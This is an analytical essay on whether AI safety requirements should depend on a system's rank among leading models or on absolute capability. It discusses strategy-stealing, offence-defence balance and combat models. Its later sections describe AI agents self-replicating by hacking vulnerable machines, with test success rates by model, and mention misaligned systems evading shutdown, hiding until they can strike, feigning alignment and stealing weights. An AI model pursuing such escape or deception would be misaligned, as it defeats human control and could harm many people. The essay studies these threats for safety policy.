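# Should alignment requirements depend on an AI system's rank or on its absolute capability?

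## The claim and the two kinds of rule

Governments and AI companies reserve their strictest safety requirements, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection against theft, for a small group of powerful AI systems. There are two basic ways to decide which systems belong to that group. An absolute threshold triggers a requirement when a system reaches a fixed level, such as an amount of computing power or a tested ability to break into networks, regardless of what other systems can do. A rank-relative rule triggers a requirement according to how a system compares with the leading systems, meaning the most capable ones in existence at the time, released or not. Its threshold rises as the leading systems improve.

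The argument for rank-relative rules starts from the view that safety depends mainly on the most capable systems being aligned at each point in time, since stronger aligned systems can contain weaker misaligned ones. If this is right, a model that needed close supervision in one year may need very little two years later, when defenders have far more capable systems. But if it is wrong, the model is still as dangerous as it was, and it goes unsupervised because the threshold for supervision has risen with the most capable systems.

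### Alignment and capability

An aligned system reliably acts as its developers and users legitimately intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats alignment as a propensity, meaning what a system tends to do with its abilities, so a very capable system can be badly aligned. Misuse differs from misalignment because the bad intention comes from a person. A criminal can have a model write malicious software, for example, without the model having any bad intention of its own. Misuse is hardest to prevent with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because anyone who downloads such a model can also remove its safeguards.

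Capability means the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. Researchers and regulators mostly measure it in three ways.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can forecast it early, which makes it convenient for regulators. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. One problem is that the same amount of compute yields a more capable model every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved every nine months the compute needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on an image-recognition task. The models just below a fixed compute threshold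 therefore become more capable over time.

Test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Scores rank models reasonably well but are much worse at showing how far apart the models are. An eight-point gap on an index is meaningless without a familiar comparison. Epoch AI gives one by noting that eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

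The length of task a model can complete gives a more intuitive scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls its version the time horizon. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is, say, 50 per cent. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

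The trend in time horizons is more certain than the figure for any one model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. But Cotra does not take the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end was close to the previous model's estimate of around five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would shift all the models in the same direction, so it would make a fixed threshold of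 20 hours much less reliable but have little effect on a ranking. Noise in a single model's score is a bigger problem for the ranking than for the threshold.

### Three claims that people run together

Advocates of rank-relative rules tend to move quickly between three claims that each need their own evidence: one about risk, one about rules, and one about how one generation of AI affects the next.

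The claim about risk is that danger depends mainly on the leading systems. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives the plainest statement of it. The damage from an unaligned agent, Barak (2025) writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, "depends on its relative power, not its absolute power", an argument that turns on the share of resources that aligned systems hold. (The essay puts its points in their strongest form on purpose, without caveats.)

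Pilz and colleagues also focus on the leaders, but their reason is timing. In their model, a system's performance depends on how much money its developer invests in compute and how efficiently that money turns into performance. Efficiency rises over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it, and a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further up. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new ability first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else follows later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the leaders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

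The two arguments differ on that qualification. If Barak is right, society can worry less about a given level of capability once aligned systems are well past it. Pilz and colleagues' model supports only the weaker view that regulators should look at the leaders *first*, because it also predicts that the dangerous ability will spread. They think the leaders' better AI models could help defend against the followers' worse ones, for instance by finding software flaws before anyone exploits them. But they name two conditions under which this defence fails. Some fields may favour the attacker so heavily that a better AI model is not enough. And where performance approaches a ceiling beyond which improvement adds little in practice, the followers catch up and the leader has almost no defensive advantage left except the ability to run more copies.

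The claim is that strict requirements should apply to whichever AI systems are the most advanced at the time. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the definition of a frontier model should evolve so that the category stays small and includes only models that warrant exceptional regulation. The EU's AI Act already uses this idea when it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Koessler and colleagues give a smaller example. The British government's 2023 definition of frontier AI referred to "today's most advanced models", and a 2024 version dropped the word "today's", so the definition began to change as models advanced.

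A moving line does not follow directly from the claim about risk. Someone could agree that the leaders matter most and still want a fixed line because it is easier to check. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* comes close to that position. It argues that regulators should concentrate on the most advanced models, which is a relative aim, but use compute thresholds, which are absolute, to find them. Someone who rejects the claim about risk could still favour a moving line because a regulator has limited staff. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows that a legal definition can combine many elements, including technical inputs, measures of capability and the setting in which a company deploys the model.

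The last claim is that an aligned leader makes the next leader easier to align. Its supporters argue by a kind of induction. People align a system that is not far beyond them, that system helps them align a slightly stronger one, and so on. On this view, human researchers never need to align a vastly superhuman system by themselves. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accordingly treats AIs of intermediate capability as the ones that human alignment researchers are most directly responsible for making safe.

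Whether the chain holds depends on how reliable each handover is. If each one works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, ten in a row will all work only about 60 per cent of the time. Supporters would answer that people can notice a bad handover and redo it. The claim is about a line of successors over time, so it has no bearing on whether the newest can contain weaker systems that other people are running. A company in third place that uses its own model to train the next one is building the same kind of chain, and has the same reasons for care as the leader.

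### Rank and lead

Rank is a system's place in the order of capability at a given time. Lead is how far the first system is ahead of the next, measured in months or as a ratio of capability. A system has the same rank whether it is first by a week or by two years.

The claim about risk depends on the second kind of fact. Suppose an aligned leading system finds a flaw in widely used software that weaker systems will also be able to find once they improve a little. Somebody has to write a fix, test it and get it installed on millions of machines. If the lead is a week, there is only a week to do all of that. Pilz and colleagues similarly say that how well social defences work in general depends on the time between the leaders discovering a harmful capability and malicious or irresponsible actors getting it.

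If capability doubles at a steady rate, a system's lead in time over its nearest rival equals the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their capabilities. A system twice as capable as its rival is a year ahead if capability doubles every year, but only three months ahead if it doubles every three months. So a leader can keep the same proportional advantage and still lose most of the time it would have had to prepare defences.

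The best-measured lead is that of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, over open-weight ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months on average since January. The lead varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven in working out furniture assembly from photographs. It also varies with the tests used. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months where the test data were private and 4 to 6 where they were public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, which is probably as precise as an estimate should be. None of these figures measures the first system's lead over the second. That lead may be much smaller, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on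 how model performance is converging at the frontier.

### Three systems, three rules

A hypothetical example shows how much the two kinds of rule can diverge over time. Systems A, B and C score 100, 80 and 40 on a test. Their scores double each year, and a system becomes dangerous at 90. One regulator covers every system that scores at least 90, another covers only the top system, and a third covers every system within 20 per cent of the leader's score.

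| | Scores of A, B, C | Fixed line at 90 | Top system only | Within 20 per cent of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100, 80, 40 | A | A | A and B |
| Year two | 200, 160, 80 | A and B | A | A and B |
| Year three | 400, 320, 160 | A, B and C | A | A and B |

The fixed line covers one system, then two, then three, while the rule for the top system always covers one and the 20 per cent rule always covers two. By year three C is well past the point of danger, but neither relative rule covers it. Leaving C out is a sensible way to save effort if A, at 400, can stop or repair whatever C does at 160. If A can't, the relative rules leave a dangerous system uncovered, and will keep doing so for as long as the pattern holds.

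The relative rules can also cover systems that are not dangerous. A year before the table begins, the scores were 50, 40 and 20. None of the systems was dangerous, but the top-system rule would have covered A, and the 20 per cent rule would have covered both A and B.

B sits exactly on the edge of the 20 per cent band, so if A had scored 101 in year one, B would have fallen outside the band and lost its obligations without changing at all. The width of the band also determines how far behind the leader a system can be, in time, and still be covered. When scores double yearly, a system scoring 80 is a little under four months behind one scoring 100. If scores doubled every three months, it would be about four weeks behind.

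A developer in B's position might argue that its system's marginal risk is low, meaning that the system adds little to the risk other developers' systems already pose. A passed 90 nearly four months before B, so B may add very little. But marginal risk can't be judged from the scores alone. B may add a lot if, for example, A is aligned and closely supervised while B is misaligned, or if B's developer publishes the weights.

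The example makes the fixed line look better than it usually is, because it assumes that danger begins at 90 and that the regulator knows this. Koessler and colleagues explain that a capability line should come from a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but that estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. Many fixed lines are instead set relative to the current frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the choice as one between lines above, at or below that frontier, which in 2024 lay at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A number picked that way reflects how systems ranked on the day of the decision, so it starts to go out of date at once, whereas a line that marks a real danger stays right until defences change.

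### What to ask of each case

Which kind of rule fits a given danger depends mostly on four questions.

1. Can a stronger system undo the harm? This turns partly on the offence-defence balance: how much effort an attack takes compared with the effort needed to stop it or limit its damage. A stolen password is easy to replace. A death is not, however capable the system that investigates it.
2. How fast can it do so? A defence that works in principle is of little use if the damage takes an hour and the repair takes a month, and much of the delay may come from people and institutions, which a better model does not necessarily speed up.
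3. How large is the lead? It has to be longer than the time the defence takes, and it has to be a lead in the relevant skill. Four months on a general index could hide a much longer or shorter one in biology.
4. Can anyone measure rank? A rank-relative rule requires someone to compare systems across rival companies, some of them unreleased, and companies have reasons to keep the evidence to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the product of unusually close access. Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers to go faster.

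## The argument that aligned systems need only hold most of the resources

The most detailed argument that danger depends on the leading systems is about resources: money, land, computers and anything else that brings influence. Suppose people with aligned AI hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and misaligned AI holds the other 1 per cent. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that, roughly speaking, those people can expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future, because they can do with their share whatever the misaligned AI does with its share.

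The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that an opponent could have used.

### Taylor's proof

Christiano builds on a proof by Jessica Taylor. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Taylor describes a game in which every player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, with the shares always adding up to one. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on some fact about the world that no player knows. The rules are the same for all players, so if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares.

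Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows how the other players choose their actions. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof for a coalition with 99 per cent of the players, where k is 100, runs as follows.

1. The coalition splits into 99 groups, each as large as the minority.
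2. Each group chooses its actions by the minority's method. If the minority rolls dice, each group rolls its own dice.
3. The game now has 100 groups of equal size that all behave in the same way, so each expects the same share.
4. The shares add up to one, so each group expects a hundredth and the coalition expects 99 hundredths.

The 99 groups don't have to coordinate with one another, which removes the worry that a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than vice versa.

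A large coalition can sometimes do much better than its share. Taylor describes a game in which only the players who pick the most popular action get anything. A majority that agrees on a randomly chosen action takes nearly the whole prize, because outsiders can only guess which action it chose.

But a bare majority can also do worse than its share. One reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half the prize. For example, suppose five people each pick red or blue, everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. Two partners who always pick different colours will gain at least 50 cents between them whatever the other three do, so the three lose every time despite being a majority. The argument therefore works well when aligned systems hold 99% of the resources, but is much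 weaker when they hold 60%.

A further difficulty, according to Taylor, is that people in the real world start from different positions. A plan to buy the land next door is no use to someone who lives elsewhere. To copy it, they would have to work out the general method behind it and apply that to their own situation, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to do this.

### What has to be true outside the game

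Christiano assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means they can decide later what to do with it. They need this flexibility because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a misaligned system may have had a fixed goal from the start, such as filling the universe with paperclips. For the assumption to hold, at least three things have to be true.

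**Equal planning ability.** People need aligned AI that is as good as the misaligned AI at finding ways to gain influence. Christiano thinks this is where the assumption is most likely to fail. For example, if every very smart AI turned out to want paperclips, people who also wanted paperclips would gain a lot by building one, but it would be a terrible plan for everyone else.

Some resources, such as money, are equally useful to their owners whatever their goals. An aligned AI can therefore make the same investments as a misaligned one and use the profits for different goals.

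Taylor's game rules out a winning first strike, because nobody can destroy the prize or remove another player. In the real world, somebody might be able to do both. If the 1 per cent can kill the 99 per cent before they respond, it doesn't help the 99 per cent that they could have struck first.

The argument bears on leading systems because it requires the aligned side to plan as well as the misaligned side. If the strongest planner is misaligned, it may find plans that nobody on the aligned side can find, and so nobody there can copy them. If the strongest planners are all aligned, a weaker misaligned system has no such advantage, even if it once led the field. This is probably the best theoretical case for a rank-relative rule.

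Christiano's argument falls well short of justifying dropping requirements on all other systems. It concerns the share of influence over the long-run future that people can expect to keep. A misaligned system could use its 1 per cent of resources to kill a million people, and the survivors might still hold 99 per cent of that influence. Most safety requirements exist to prevent harm of that kind, which the argument doesn't address. The argument also depends on resources, not just skill, so a misaligned system in second place that runs on half the world's computers would not count as a 1 per cent minority.

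People would also have to acquire 99 per cent of the resources in the first place. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that people who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent and didn't fight each other would probably keep that share. But in the scenarios he usually worries about, developers fail to solve alignment and deploy misaligned systems anyway, and those systems end up with most of the resources.

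### Threats, fragile humans and hidden plans

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. Some, such as changes in values between human generations, have little to do with AI safety rules. The ones that matter most here involve threats, human weakness and plans that people can't see or understand.

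Suppose 99 per cent of agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another, and the 1 per cent threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy, because they would be threatening to destroy what they already have. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is but says it could be a big deal. Wei Dai added in the comments on the post that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI for that purpose. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. Wrecking something often takes far fewer resources than protecting it, and these people have nothing of their own to protect.

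Christiano's general reply to such cases is that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, as a government stops an armed gang, so it doesn't have to copy the minority. That seems right, but only if the majority notices the threat in time and agrees on what to do about it, and having the best AI doesn't guarantee either.

Human bodies are also vulnerable. People need food, air and a livable climate, so a system that cares only about paperclips could threaten them with an engineered plague or ecological collapse, and people couldn't threaten the system in the same way. Christiano answers that machines rely on complex infrastructure, which may be just as fragile. As a last resort, people could go into storage and have their AI revive them later, though Christiano admits that most would hate this and thinks it almost certainly won't be necessary.

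People can also be manipulated. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing what the user wants. The user could avoid this by talking to people only under very controlled conditions, but few would accept living that way.

People also want to spend resources on things other than influence. Christiano estimates that if the misaligned AI spends all its resources on shaping the future and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. He regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority might partly recover by taxing whoever saves the most.

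Dai's main objection was that humans can't copy a strategy they can't see or understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI doesn't need to observe the opponent, because it searches for ways to gain influence by the same kind of procedure as its opponent and should find something equally good.

Dai did not think this solved the problem, and gave the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. The human player can tell that the opponent is getting the better positions, but can only respond by handing over every move to another AI. An aligned AI that waits for its user to understand and approve each move will lose to one that doesn't wait. Christiano answered that the user's instruction would be much broader, such as to gather useful resources and leave the user in control of them. An AI with that instruction would gather whatever its rivals were finding useful. They hadn't settled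 the matter when Christiano left the discussion for lack of time. The broader instruction removes much of the handicap, but it requires people to approve plans they don't understand in detail, and so to be very confident that the AI is aligned.

Another difficulty is that a misaligned system's best plan may be to hide until it can strike. The aligned side could think of the same plan, but hiding would not help, because it needs to discover that the other system exists. Someone has to monitor the places where such a system could be running, including the servers of companies far behind the leaders.

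Dai also suggested that the assumption is better seen as a goal. People could work towards a world in which aligned systems can match anything that misaligned systems do. If that proves too hard, they would do better to get governments to prevent misaligned systems from arising, or to build an advantage so large that matching doesn't matter. Christiano said the post meant it as an assumption for use in other arguments, and agreed that the research goal of making it true could use a better name. The difference matters for regulation, because a government that relaxes its rules for weaker systems on the assumption that the leading systems can contain them has to check that they can.

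### Values that compete better

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, supposes that people have solved alignment without making AI systems less capable, and asks whether good values might lose anyway.

The main example is what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values. A system with these values wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible, with no further use for what it consumes. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A system that wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would find this absurd. It would also have a reason to agree with its rivals to slow down, which the locust-like system lacks because it wants the burning itself.

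Good values can also handicap a system in more ordinary ways. It may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, may need to protect frail humans, and may stop to think about whether a plan is right. A rival that does none of this could pull ahead even if it is no more capable.

One commenter on the talk replied that there is about an 80 per cent chance that conflict in space favours the defender. If it does, a locust-like system couldn't take what others already held. On that estimate, the expected loss from leaving such systems unchecked would be perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about space warfare, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a figure like 80 per cent. Even if the figure is right, losing a fifth of the future's value would be an enormous loss.

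Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need some limits on competition. People could ban the creation of agents with locust-like values, or keep such agents from growing strong enough to matter. A ban would apply to a system because of its values, however low it ranked. Containment would require watching these agents while they were still weak, when a rule based on rank would ignore them. Carlsmith also worries that an authority powerful enough to enforce these limits could become a tyranny or halt growth and learning.

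### Barak on surviving an unaligned superintelligence

Boaz Barak defends the claim about risk more directly, and on a shorter timescale. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Barak's example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs and a leader he calls one of the most misaligned individuals who ever lived. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today ranks 178th in income per person, and other states keep it in check.

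Barak treats intelligence as a product of compute, which is divided among attackers, defenders and ordinary business. The present order survives because the police, armies and others who keep the peace have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI will multiply what each side can do with its resources. It may help attackers more than defenders, but not infinitely more, so some ratio of defensive to offensive resources should still keep people safe.

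Barak also expects the difficulty of an attack to rise steeply with its size. Killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extremely hard. It is also unclear whether attackers lack intelligence. Before Pearl Harbor and 9/11, the defenders were the ones who needed more of it.

Barak therefore concludes that there is no fixed level of intelligence at which one misaligned system means doom. This is close to a direct argument against absolute thresholds, but it depends on aligned systems having a lead. Barak expects them to discover each dangerous technology first, which would give people time to prepare. It is uncertain how much time they would have, and Barak predicts in the same essay that powerful AI agents will already be in wide use by the time AI can do expert research on its own.

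The North Korean example also supports Barak less than it first appears to. North Korea's weakness limits what it can gain, but it could still kill millions of people in a day. The stronger states have not taken its bombs away and rely mostly on its rulers' wish to stay alive, which a misaligned AI might not share.

One of several readers who answered Barak in the comments expected superintelligent AI to bring about a hundred years of technological progress in five, including many very lethal inventions. Defenders would have to cope quickly with every one of them. If they had a 90 per cent chance of success each time, and the chances were independent, seven such inventions would make at least one failure more likely than not. Barak replied that this treated the advantage of attack over defence as infinite. The commenter said the argument didn't require that, because a defence can be possible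 in principle but not achievable in time. People in 1825, for example, could not have stopped an asteroid with a few years' warning.

I think the reader was right in the sense that matters for rules, because a finite ratio doesn't protect anyone if the defenders can't reach it in time.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of Barak's conclusion. He thought that people might win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, but that the outcome would depend heavily on which AIs the defenders could trust. The two disagreed more about biological attack, and they discussed whether attackers might have an advantage of more than a hundred to one.

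Another commenter agreed that things would probably be fine if power were spread across many projects and most superintelligent systems were aligned at any given time, but expected neither. The commenter argued that misaligned systems are easier to build, so companies that align theirs will move more slowly, and the most powerful systems will tend to be misaligned. Barak answered that customers want AI that does what they ask, which gives companies a commercial reason to spend more on alignment. The commenter replied that a system that only pretends to be aligned would look just as useful until it was too late.

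That reply is a serious problem for any rule that relies on the leading systems being aligned, because customers would reward a system that pretends to be aligned as readily as one that is. Another comment pointed out that if developers fail at alignment, their systems may all go wrong for the same reason. Having several leading systems would then offer much less protection than it would if they failed independently.

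### LeCun's good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the idea more bluntly in a January 2024 interview with TIME. Asked what would happen if someone gave an AI the urge to dominate, he replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI" (Perrigo, *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*). He said smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, much as police and armies deal with badly behaved people.

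LeCun's version depends on rank more than Barak's does. Barak's requires the defenders to have more intelligence in total, whereas LeCun expects the good systems to be individually smarter. He is confident of this because people set the goals of AI systems and would have no reason to build in a drive to dominate.

In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, disputes LeCun's argument in a public debate that good AIs would stop bad ones. Byrnes argues that they can't if nobody knows how to build a powerful good AI, and he thinks LeCun's own proposed design would produce systems that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. If Byrnes is right about the design, it would not supply the good AIs that LeCun's argument relies on.

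Byrnes also compares the disagreement to two views of fire in a modern city. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread. The fire chief has to treat their spread as an extremely serious problem, because the fire department's work is one of the reasons it's rare. LeCun's prediction could likewise come true through years of effort to align the strongest systems, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason to make less effort.

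The law may prevent aligned systems from stopping a dangerous one even if they are strong enough to do it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the people and companies who control a defensive AI must obey the law and are liable if they break it. They may not be allowed to let it break into someone else's computers to shut down a dangerous system there. A government could give certain defenders that authority, as it does with the police, but it would have to decide in advance who they are and what they may do.

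## Many weaker misaligned systems against a few stronger aligned ones

Barak and LeCun expect aligned systems to win because they will have more intelligence, either in total or individually. Copying complicates this argument because anyone who has a model's weights, the parameters that make it up, can run as many copies as their computers can handle. A misaligned model that obtained its own weights could do the same. A hundred thousand copies of a two-year-old system might manage things that a single copy could not.

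### Agents that copy themselves

In rogue replication, AI agents copy themselves onto computers without permission and keep running outside anyone's control. METR introduced it as a threat model in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's concern as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

Weaker misaligned agents would need computing power, and either money or stolen access to keep it. According to *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), they could get it by running on someone else's account with an AI company, breaking into computers and installing an open-weight model, copying their own weights out of their developer's systems, or recruiting agents that are already running. The population grows only if it gains agents faster than existing ones run out of money, lose access or get caught.

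How large a self-replicating population could become depends on how fast it doubles and how long it goes unchecked. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that a population running on cheap household devices would take days to double. If it doubled every three days (an illustrative figure), one copy would become about a million in 60 days, provided there were enough devices. To stop that growth, defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the copies every day.

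The aligned systems would also have to find the misaligned ones. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, by which time one copy would have become ten. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents limit the agents' number and spending in advance. But once a population has spread across many owners' machines, there is no central off switch, and nobody has the authority to shut all of it down.

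### What the tests have found

Early tests measured the necessary skills one at a time. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attempt tasks such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks needed for financial services. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

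In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they found had conflicting results. They also warned that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically.

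Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence. They put an agent on one machine and a web application with a deliberate security flaw on another. The agent had to break into the second machine, install a copy of a model there and get it running. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Type | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
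| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in a third of their runs (16 of 48 and 12 of 36), though so few runs allow only a rough comparison. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre chip, which rents for a dollar or two an hour. A rule based on general rank would probably not have covered it.

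The copies could also copy themselves. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single initial instruction. Air and colleagues then stopped the trial.

The targets were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The target also needed enough specialised chips to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that have these chips and are weak enough to break into would probably be the main bottleneck for a population in the wild.

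Zhou and Freeman looked at whether a population could do without those servers. Saxton (2026) recounts in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, or about 34,000 a day, which is enough for some work but very slow. If a model in a data centre writes 50 tokens a second, matching its speed would take roughly 1,900 of the boxes.

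In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman call this an upper bound because they had left the devices accessible without a password. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. At their usual rate of improvement, they would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

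All of these tests measure what a model can do when asked. AISI reported no unprompted attempts to replicate in its evaluations. That matters less if people deliberately release agents that can replicate. Such a release would be misuse, but the agent could keep running long after its owner lost control of it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that the 2026 version removed this trigger. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, where it can no longer hold up a release.

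### Contests of total strength

Suppose many weak misaligned systems fight a few strong aligned ones. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two laws of combat in 1916, and they differ widely on how much better the aligned systems have to be.

Under the linear law, the battle is a series of duels, so a side's strength is its number of fighters multiplied by their quality, meaning how fast one fighter can knock out opponents. A side outnumbered ten to one can match the other side if its fighters are ten times as good.

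Under the square law, everyone can attack at once and choose targets freely. If side A has *A* fighters of quality *a*, and side B has *B* fighters of quality *b*, then A loses *bB* fighters per minute and B loses *aA*. The sides are evenly matched when they lose the same fraction of their fighters per minute:

*bB/A* = *aA/B*, or *aA*² = *bB*²

Under the square law, a side's strength is the quality of its fighters multiplied by the square of their number, so a side outnumbered ten to one needs fighters who are a hundred times as good. For example, 1,000 aligned systems facing 100,000 misaligned ones would have to be 100 times as good under the linear law and 10,000 times as good under the square law.

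The linear law is a reasonable model if each aligned system guards one network and intruders arrive one at a time. The square law is better if a hundred intruders can work on the same network before the guard has dealt with any of them. A regulator can't use either law to determine how large a lead is enough, because nobody knows how quality in Lanchester's sense relates to a benchmark score. A system that scores twice as high might be a hundred times as good at catching intruders, or no better.

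The weaker systems also may not outnumber the stronger ones. The companies with the strongest models own enormous data centres, and a population of weaker systems scattered across hacked television boxes would have to be very large to do as much work as one data centre. The aligned side could well have both more computing power and better models.

### Harms that need only one success

Some harms don't depend on total strength, because an attacker has to succeed only once. If *N* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

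If agents make 100,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, at least one is almost certain to succeed (99.995 per cent). A defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work still leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the defence would have to make each attempt about a thousand times less likely to work.

For example, a population of weak agents might try to steal a leading model's weights and fail thousands of times, losing very little each time. If it succeeded once, it could run a copy of the leading model on any computers large enough, and the gap in quality that the defenders relied on would shrink or disappear.

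The formula exaggerates the danger when the attempts aren't independent. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so a defence that stops one copy may stop most of the others. If 100,000 copies had only 100 distinct ideas, and each idea had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 1 per cent. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless we also know how varied they are. But agents can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

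### When both sides invest more

A better AI model can help both attackers and defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws to study what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. In both cases, extra investment helps the attacker when the sides are investing little and the defender when they are investing a lot.

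In an invasion, two small armies can't cover a long border. Making both larger at first gives the attacker more strength to push through the gaps, but if both keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops to close them.

A calculation illustrates the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find each flaw with probability *f*. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can get in if they find at least one that the defenders missed. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*))^10.

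| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that attackers have a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
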